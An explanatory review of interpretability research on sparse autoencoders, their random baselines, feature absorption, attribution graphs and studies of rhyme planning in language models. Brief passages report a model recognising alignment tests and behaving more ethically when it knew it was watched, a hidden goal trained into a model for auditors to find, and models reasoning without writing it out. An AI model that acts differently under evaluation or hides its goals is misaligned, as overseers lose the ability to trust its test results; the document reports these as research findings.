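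With a full suite of sparse autoencoders, a researcher can run "The Space Needle is in downtown" once and list the active features at "Needle" in every layer. This is closer to searching the model for a concept than to describing a single site. But each layer's dictionary is trained separately, so a feature in layer 10 has no built-in counterpart in layer 11. McDougall and colleagues list matching features between neighbouring layers as an open problem. If a Seattle feature is missing from one layer, the dictionary may have failed to capture information that the layer does contain.

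The size of the dictionaries also matters. The Gemma 3 suite has about 16,000 or 256,000 features at most sites, and a million at a few. If the relation between frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, a dictionary of 16,000 features will mostly have dedicated features for concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens. The Space Needle is surely rarer than that. The features listed for "Needle" would then be broader ones, such as landmarks and Seattle, and the first layer where both are active might not be the one where the model recognises the building.

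## Tests of whether sparse features belong to the model

An autoencoder will split almost any set of vectors into features. A feature that looks meaningful may reflect how the language model codes a concept, but it may also come from patterns in the text, the sparsity penalty, or the autoencoder's random initialization. Researchers have tried to tell these sources apart by changing one at a time.

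### Activations with known features

Researchers can build artificial activations from known features and check whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations rather than in each one) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each dictionary had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones per activation, matching the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with any learned direction was above 0.8.

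In a version of the data where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 feature directions. BatchTopK found 3. TopK found 99.9 percent, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and the other designs had learned different directions that reconstructed the activations moderately well. This is possible because the 3,200 directions overlap in only 100 dimensions, so many combinations of 20 directions land near the same point.

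In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages give rare features the same weight as common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent for about 99 percent. The low recovery is therefore partly the same shortage of rare concepts that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The failure with equal frequencies is more damaging, because rarity cannot explain it. Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder still, since real features are correlated. But the artificial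 data also have unusually many active features, one for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the autoencoders they trained on a real model.

### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary autoencoders alongside handicapped ones, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text. They built three baselines by interfering with either the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the feature directions:

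- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, and only the encoder learns. If it scores as well as an ordinary autoencoder on some test, the test cannot show that training found the right directions.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the directions, so a random vector determines which texts activate a feature most. An equal score here means that the test cannot show that training found the right activation patterns.
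- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It tests whether modest adjustments are enough for a good score.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5 percent of training, the autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved.

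Korznikov and colleagues compared the autoencoders on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 random features, and another used the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For causal editing, they transferred feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The editing score averages the intended change and the preservation of everything else.

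On each test, the best baseline came close to the ordinary autoencoder, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the best baseline differed between tests, as the results for BatchTopK show.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
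| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline is competitive on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder did well on interpretability, but only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

Guessing gives 0.5 on interpretability and probing. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the city and succeed completely on the rest. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better. In layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the ordinary autoencoder, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so it means very little that the baselines match the ordinary autoencoder there.

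Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds and ran 30 statistical comparisons across two designs and three layers, one of them in Llama-3-8B. The ordinary autoencoder was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no difference.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced two of the three headline results, is also less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost perpendicular to any given true direction t. The direction 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t, whereas two random directions typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting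 point, but a feature can be useful without matching a true direction that closely. When they tightened the constraint to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the model, because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, it scored 0.67 on probing.

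The experiments show that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. A new design should clearly beat such baselines before anyone draws that conclusion. The experiments don't show that ordinary features are random, because in every baseline one half of the autoencoder still learns from a trained model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their result as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

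Some evidence for individual features comes from changing them. For example, raising and lowering Claude's feature for errors in code has opposite effects. Interpretability and probing scores don't measure such effects, so the baselines' success on those tests isn't directly relevant to this evidence.

### Transformers with random weights

Another test keeps the autoencoder intact and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that autoencoders produce features even when the transformer has learned nothing.

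An untrained transformer still gives every occurrence of "Needle" the same starting vector, and the layers above pass much of it along. An autoencoder could learn a feature for that vector, and the feature's examples would look coherent simply because the same word appears in the text of each one.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is harder to explain in this way, because a network with random weights would not be expected to represent photographs of the bridge and its name in several scripts along a common direction. The feature therefore very probably reflects something Claude learned. Many other features are supported only by a list of similar texts, and for those the lack of a comparison with an untrained model is a serious gap.

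### Other seeds and other data

If features belong to the model, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier findings. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are nevertheless similar, even between language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds.

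The three findings are consistent with each other if some parts of the activation space have no preferred axes. Suppose a model uses a plane for some continuous quantity, such as the time of the week. One autoencoder may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the other. An autoencoder trained with a different seed would still support the claim that the model codes the time of the week in this plane, but it might not support the claim that the model has a feature for Tuesday.

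Ghosh and colleagues tested how agreement between autoencoders depends on the amount of training data. They trained four autoencoder designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and compared each autoencoder with one trained for the same number of steps on 500 million activations. They paired the two autoencoders' features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. Because this pairing can include poor matches, they separately counted the features with a strict match.

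For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 percent with 5 million activations to 29 percent with 50 million. Scores on standard tests changed much less. The reconstruction gap was modest at 5 million and almost zero at 25 million. Single-feature probing was about equally accurate across data sizes, and automatic interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. An autoencoder can evidently do well on these tests even if its dictionary shares very few features with the one it would have learned from more data.

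The 29 percent is hard to interpret alone, because two autoencoders trained on all the data with different seeds would not agree completely either. More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't determine which dictionary training finds when several score equally well on the training objective. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries from the smaller and larger samples converge as data increases, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The differences between seeds are a reason to doubt that the solution is unique, at least for some features.

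The choice of activations used to train a dictionary also affects how interpretable it looks. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as spread out as possible. The spread-out samples gave higher interpretability scores in 79 percent of the comparisons but worse reconstruction. A researcher can thus make a dictionary look more interpretable by choosing different training samples, without changing the language model.

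Agreement between dictionaries is a useful minimum requirement for a claim about an individual feature. It rules out the seed, and perhaps the sample, as an explanation for the feature, but the text and sparsity penalty are the same in both runs and could still lead both autoencoders to the same artefact.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can affect which features an autoencoder learns even when the language model's code is simple and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. One such effect is feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide broad features into narrower ones. Suppose a model represents every landmark with (1, 0), and adds (0, 1) for American landmarks and (0, −1) for European ones. An autoencoder with a single feature would learn the direction (1, 0), which represents landmarks in general. With two features, it could learn (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71,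 −0.71), and reconstruct every activation exactly with one active feature. The dictionary would then have separate features for American and European landmarks but none for landmarks in general, although the model still represents all of them with a shared direction.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains in the dictionary and looks correct. Ghosh and colleagues define absorption as a failure in which other features partly capture a concept that the concept's main feature should represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines it together with splitting.

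An invented example with two landmarks shows how the L1 penalty causes absorption. The model again represents "landmark" as (1, 0), but this time it adds (0, 1) only for the Space Needle. The activation is (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (1, 1) for the Space Needle. A faithful dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An absorbing dictionary keeps (1, 0) for landmarks but uses (0.71, 0.71) for the Space Needle. The table gives each feature's strength and the L1 penalty, with weight λ.

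| | Colosseum | Space Needle |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: landmark feature | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful: Space Needle feature | 0 | 1 |
| Faithful: penalty | λ | 2λ |
| Absorbing: landmark feature | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing: Space Needle feature | 0 | 1.41 |
| Absorbing: penalty | λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the absorbing dictionary. A penalty on the number of active features would also be lower, because the absorbing dictionary uses one active feature for the Space Needle instead of two. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the absorbing dictionary's feature strengths. The encoder row (1, −1) gives the landmark feature a strength of 1 for the Colosseum and 0 for the Space Needle, and the row (0, 1.41) gives the other feature strengths of 0 and 1.41.

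In the absorbing dictionary, the landmark feature activates on sensible examples but not on the Space Needle. Someone who inspects it may conclude that the model does not treat the Space Needle as a landmark, even though the activation has the full value of 1 along the landmark direction and a linear probe would easily detect it. Interventions also go wrong. Setting the landmark feature to zero at "Needle" changes nothing, because it is already zero, and setting the Space Needle feature to zero deletes the information that it is a landmark along with everything else the feature encodes.

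The arrangement works only because the Space Needle is always a landmark. If the activation (0, 1) also occurred, the absorbing dictionary would wrongly rebuild it as (1, 1). But pairs of a general and a specific concept are very common, and training on more of them does not push the autoencoder to stop absorbing. Consistent with this, Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 1 to 10 percent of the data often did better on a standard test for absorption than those trained on all of it.

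### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Features with holes of this kind would be unreliable detectors, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team found sparse autoencoders disappointing for detection. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's negative results and its decision to give such research a lower priority. The team explained its reasoning at greater length that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

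Probes restricted to a few interpretable features generally did not hold up better than probes on the whole activation when tested on texts unlike their training examples. The team had expected them to, because a probe on the whole activation can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones, and a restricted probe should have less opportunity to do so. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, the attempt to remove a model's knowledge of a topic.

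The failed prediction is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that each feature is one of the model's own variables, cleanly separated from the rest. The features might be real but incomplete, either because of absorption or because the autoencoder leaves out part of the activation. A probe on the whole activation would still have the missing information. The reason for the failure makes little difference to someone who wants a detector. The comparison of methods is the place for direct tests of whether features isolate the variables a model computes with.

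According to Google DeepMind, a researcher who already knows which concept to study is better off building a dataset for it, but sparse autoencoders are a powerful tool for finding things that nobody thought to look for. As examples, the team says autoencoders helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model, show that a model plans ahead in its text without writing the plan down, and discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

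The hidden goal is the best test of the three because the right answer was known: one group of researchers trained the goal into a model, and others, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. The planning result is also supported by a method that does not use a sparse dictionary. Researchers had found that when Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of that line. Anthropic later applied the other method to Claude Opus 4.6, which led to the same interpretation.

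Discovery requires less of a dictionary than detection does. It can succeed even if the dictionary is incomplete and would contain different features if trained with another seed, as long as some features suggest a hypothesis that other experiments then confirm. But three successes don't show how often features suggest false hypotheses, and the random baselines show that even a feature with an almost random direction can have a plausible description. The reply is a convincing defence of using features to generate hypotheses, but it gives no reason to accept a feature's label without further tests.

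### Changes of priority at the laboratories

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In December 2025, the team wrote that it thought it would have learned faster from practical tasks, because nobody could say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant. It also wrote that the remaining error "shows no signs of going away".

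Sparse autoencoders gave an especially discouraging result on one practical task, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. The model had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests, because it recognised them and chose its most ethical responses. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

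The team says it lowered the technique's priority because the benefits did not justify the amount of research the field was devoting to it. It does not concede that features are artefacts or that the technique is useless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still welcomes work that uses autoencoders to find evidence of scheming, though it regards this area as no longer neglected.

In May 2026, Anthropic presented a method that dispenses with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation with a short text instead of a list of features. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

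1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation, AR(z).
3. Training changes both copies so as to reduce the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖². The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

The trained pairs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. In the poem, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

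The method replaces one form of this section's problem with another, because its objective rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text means what it appears to mean. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The plausible wording may therefore come partly from the verbalizer's skill at writing. Some descriptions are verifiably false. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may get the theme right but name a king whom the text never mentions.

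These descriptions need independent checks, just as features do. One check involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers investigated, they found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

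Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise three objections to sparse autoencoders. A dictionary can express an activation only as a sum of entries from a fixed vocabulary, it has unpredictable gaps, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), makes the last point more gently, saying that the company has learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and related tools but that they "don't speak for themselves". These objections mainly concern what the features can express and how easily people can read them. They leave open whether the features a dictionary does contain are real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their method as a complement to existing ones. A dictionary has an advantage for locating a concept because it assigns a direction to each feature, whereas a paragraph about an activation does not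 show which part of the vector corresponds to which phrase.

Anthropic also continued to work on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026 it published a note from its fellowship programme that calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

The larger change came in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail. Sparse autoencoders were a central tool of the older programme. By putting that programme second, the team concedes that full decomposition is unlikely to produce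 useful results soon.

The change of course is much weaker evidence about the features themselves. One of Lindsey's reasons for it is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5.2 does more than its predecessors, so people may no longer be able to find out what went wrong by reading the models' text. Another is that a growing number of incidents need investigation. Both would be good reasons even if every feature in every dictionary corresponded exactly to a concept in the model.

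## Tracing circuits through sparse features

A list of active features does not show how the model uses them. Activation patching measures effects on the output, but mostly for whole heads and layers, which take part in many unrelated tasks. Several groups have combined sparse feature extraction with patching: they patch single features and trace the effect of one feature on another, so that a circuit can be described as a chain of labelled concepts.

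### Features and error terms as sites for patching

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer, and wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and ε is the error, meaning everything the reconstruction misses. The two add up to the original activation, so the model's output stays the same, and every feature and every error term becomes a site that one can patch. To estimate the effects, they used attribution patching, averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations because a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers. The circuit consists of the features and error terms whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

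Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the verb belongs to "athlete". To score a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures the preference for the right verb form, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. Across four sentence types, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance. Circuits built from neurons, which here means single coordinates of the same activations, needed about 1,500 to account for half.

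The comparison gives the features an advantage, because one error term is a whole vector and can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. The circuit they labelled for the athlete sentences had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference. Its structure does make sense. Some features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause that modifies the subject and help carry the number to the clause's end, and others promote singular or plural verbs.

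A second experiment is better evidence that the labels are useful. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which profession and gender always went together. On balanced data, it was only 61.9 percent accurate. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5 percent, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

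### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Gradients only approximate the effect of one feature on another, because the effect usually passes through MLP layers, and their neurons do not respond linearly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

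a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l)x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)a(1) + … + D(l→l)a(l)

Here a(l) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer l, ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output, and D(k→l) holds the directions that features from layer k write at layer l.

To explain the model's next token on one prompt, they build an attribution graph in four steps.

1. They run the original model and save its attention weights, its normalising divisors and its MLP outputs.
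2. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference. On this prompt, the result matches the original model exactly.
3. They freeze the attention weights, divisors and error terms. Everything left between two features is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms.
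4. They remove nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives three inputs. A "Texas" feature with strength 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.2. The graph shows these contributions as three arrows, and the "Austin" feature becomes active if their sum, 3, exceeds its threshold.

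### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, using 30 million features. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or first identified the state.

In the graph's two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and those promoting capitals both feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas.

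Because the graph describes the replacement model and not Haiku, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

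They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this. Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but only with a stronger intervention.

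Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the changes in Haiku's answers. Those changes are good evidence that the Texas step can determine the answer, but they do not measure how much Haiku normally relies on that step compared with the shortcut.

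### What the replacement misses

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement without error terms on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completes correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With their largest dictionary, of 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for Haiku, so the graphs of Haiku probably leave out more.

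The graphs represent the missing part as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt and 39 percent from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt's share was only 37 percent. The problem is worst for unusual text. When a user asked Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

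A transcoder with no error might still compute its outputs differently from the model. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the reinforcement. More broadly, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the real model. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

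Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but not how common those mechanisms are.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention weights causes a more serious gap. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that a head copied the name. The graph doesn't explain why the head attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part of the task.

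Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by applying features to queries and keys. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is a product of the two residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix W between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

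score(i, j) = Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ(i) fᵦ(j) (dₐᵀWdᵦ) + terms for biases and errors

If one feature has strength 2 at the query position, another has strength 3 at the key position, and dₐᵀWdᵦ is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Researchers can sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the labels of the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given effect. An effect between distant transcoder features can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each arrow in the graph crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

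In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copy the name respond to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads to get this effect, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

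Haiku says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Using the same method, the researchers found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. They had expected Haiku to retrieve "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. When they lowered a yellow feature and raised a red one in the queries of these heads only, in the yellow prompt, the attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

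These scores still explain only part of an attention weight. The softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to a word mainly because the others scored low, and the method does not yet detect such cases automatically. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint query-key space differently, into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A head's score is high when the features in the query and the key align within these parts.

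### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph applies to a single prompt. It would be more useful to read the connections between features directly from the weights, so that they applied to every prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that Anthropic's team studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights, which make the connections hard to read this way.

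Superposition makes circuits hard to trace. When the directions of two concepts overlap, the weights contain a connection between them even if that connection has no function.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output words. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" should lead to "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

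It rarely does so, because other parts of the model outweigh its effect. Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effect on the output probabilities, and the one to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest ones from "IN". "E" ranked second by this measure. The size of a connection's weight, whether large or small, is therefore a poor guide to its importance in a circuit.

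Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the remaining 30 percent are still about 100 million connections, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect they need a better set of features, since filtering these connections differently is unlikely to leave far fewer. Researchers cannot yet produce a readable circuit for a whole model, even one with a single layer.

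### Where a model plans its rhymes

Rhyming couplets have become a test of whether feature-based circuits and activation patching locate a concept in the same place. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the language model Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. When they suppressed both and activated a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Across 25 random poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that position made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time.

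The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them led Haiku to write a different transition that suited "habit". This is evidence that Haiku can choose an ending first and write towards it. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to look for the same thing in open models. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They copied the residual stream at one position from a source run into the other run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the first line in the source run. The table gives the percentages for patching all layers at once.

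| Model | Patch at the last word (%) | Patch at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In every Qwen3 and Llama-3 model, the effect at the line break was no greater than noise. Only Gemma-3-27B resembled Haiku. Around its layer 30, the effect moved from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how much they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching only the path through the top five heads redirected 57 percent of rhymes, compared with 63 percent for the best single-layer patch of the whole residual stream.

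The studies of Haiku and Qwen3 also differ in method. Lindsey and colleagues amplified features for one chosen word, which often did not rhyme with the first line, and checked whether the second line ended in it. Strong amplification might work even if the model normally gets its rhyme from somewhere else. Ma and Rui inserted a state that the model itself had produced, then counted rhymes. Their patch at the line break leaves the first line's original last word in place, so it could fail in a model that can read the rhyme from either position. Their prompts also included the first few words of the second line, which left the model less to plan.

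Other experiments help separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Ma and Rui repeated their test by steering along the average difference between two rhymes. Steering at the line break redirected 85 to 95 percent of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B but again had no effect above noise in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, then built transcoder circuits for Qwen3. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of a couplet's first line. The models start the second line with little planning and attend back to these features only near its end. Steering these features changed the rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets in the largest models. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better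 than the original lines did, so there was little sign that the models were writing towards it.

Qwen3-14B does plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant" before producing the article, and these features help it choose "an" over "a".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used both sparse features and activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. Steering a word's features at the line break made that word the first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme redirected 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which may favour features that act on the next word. The patch does not depend on that selection, and it gave the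 same negative result.

The methods also agree in positive cases. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could steer the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break in Gemma, but a similar feature in Llama is not.

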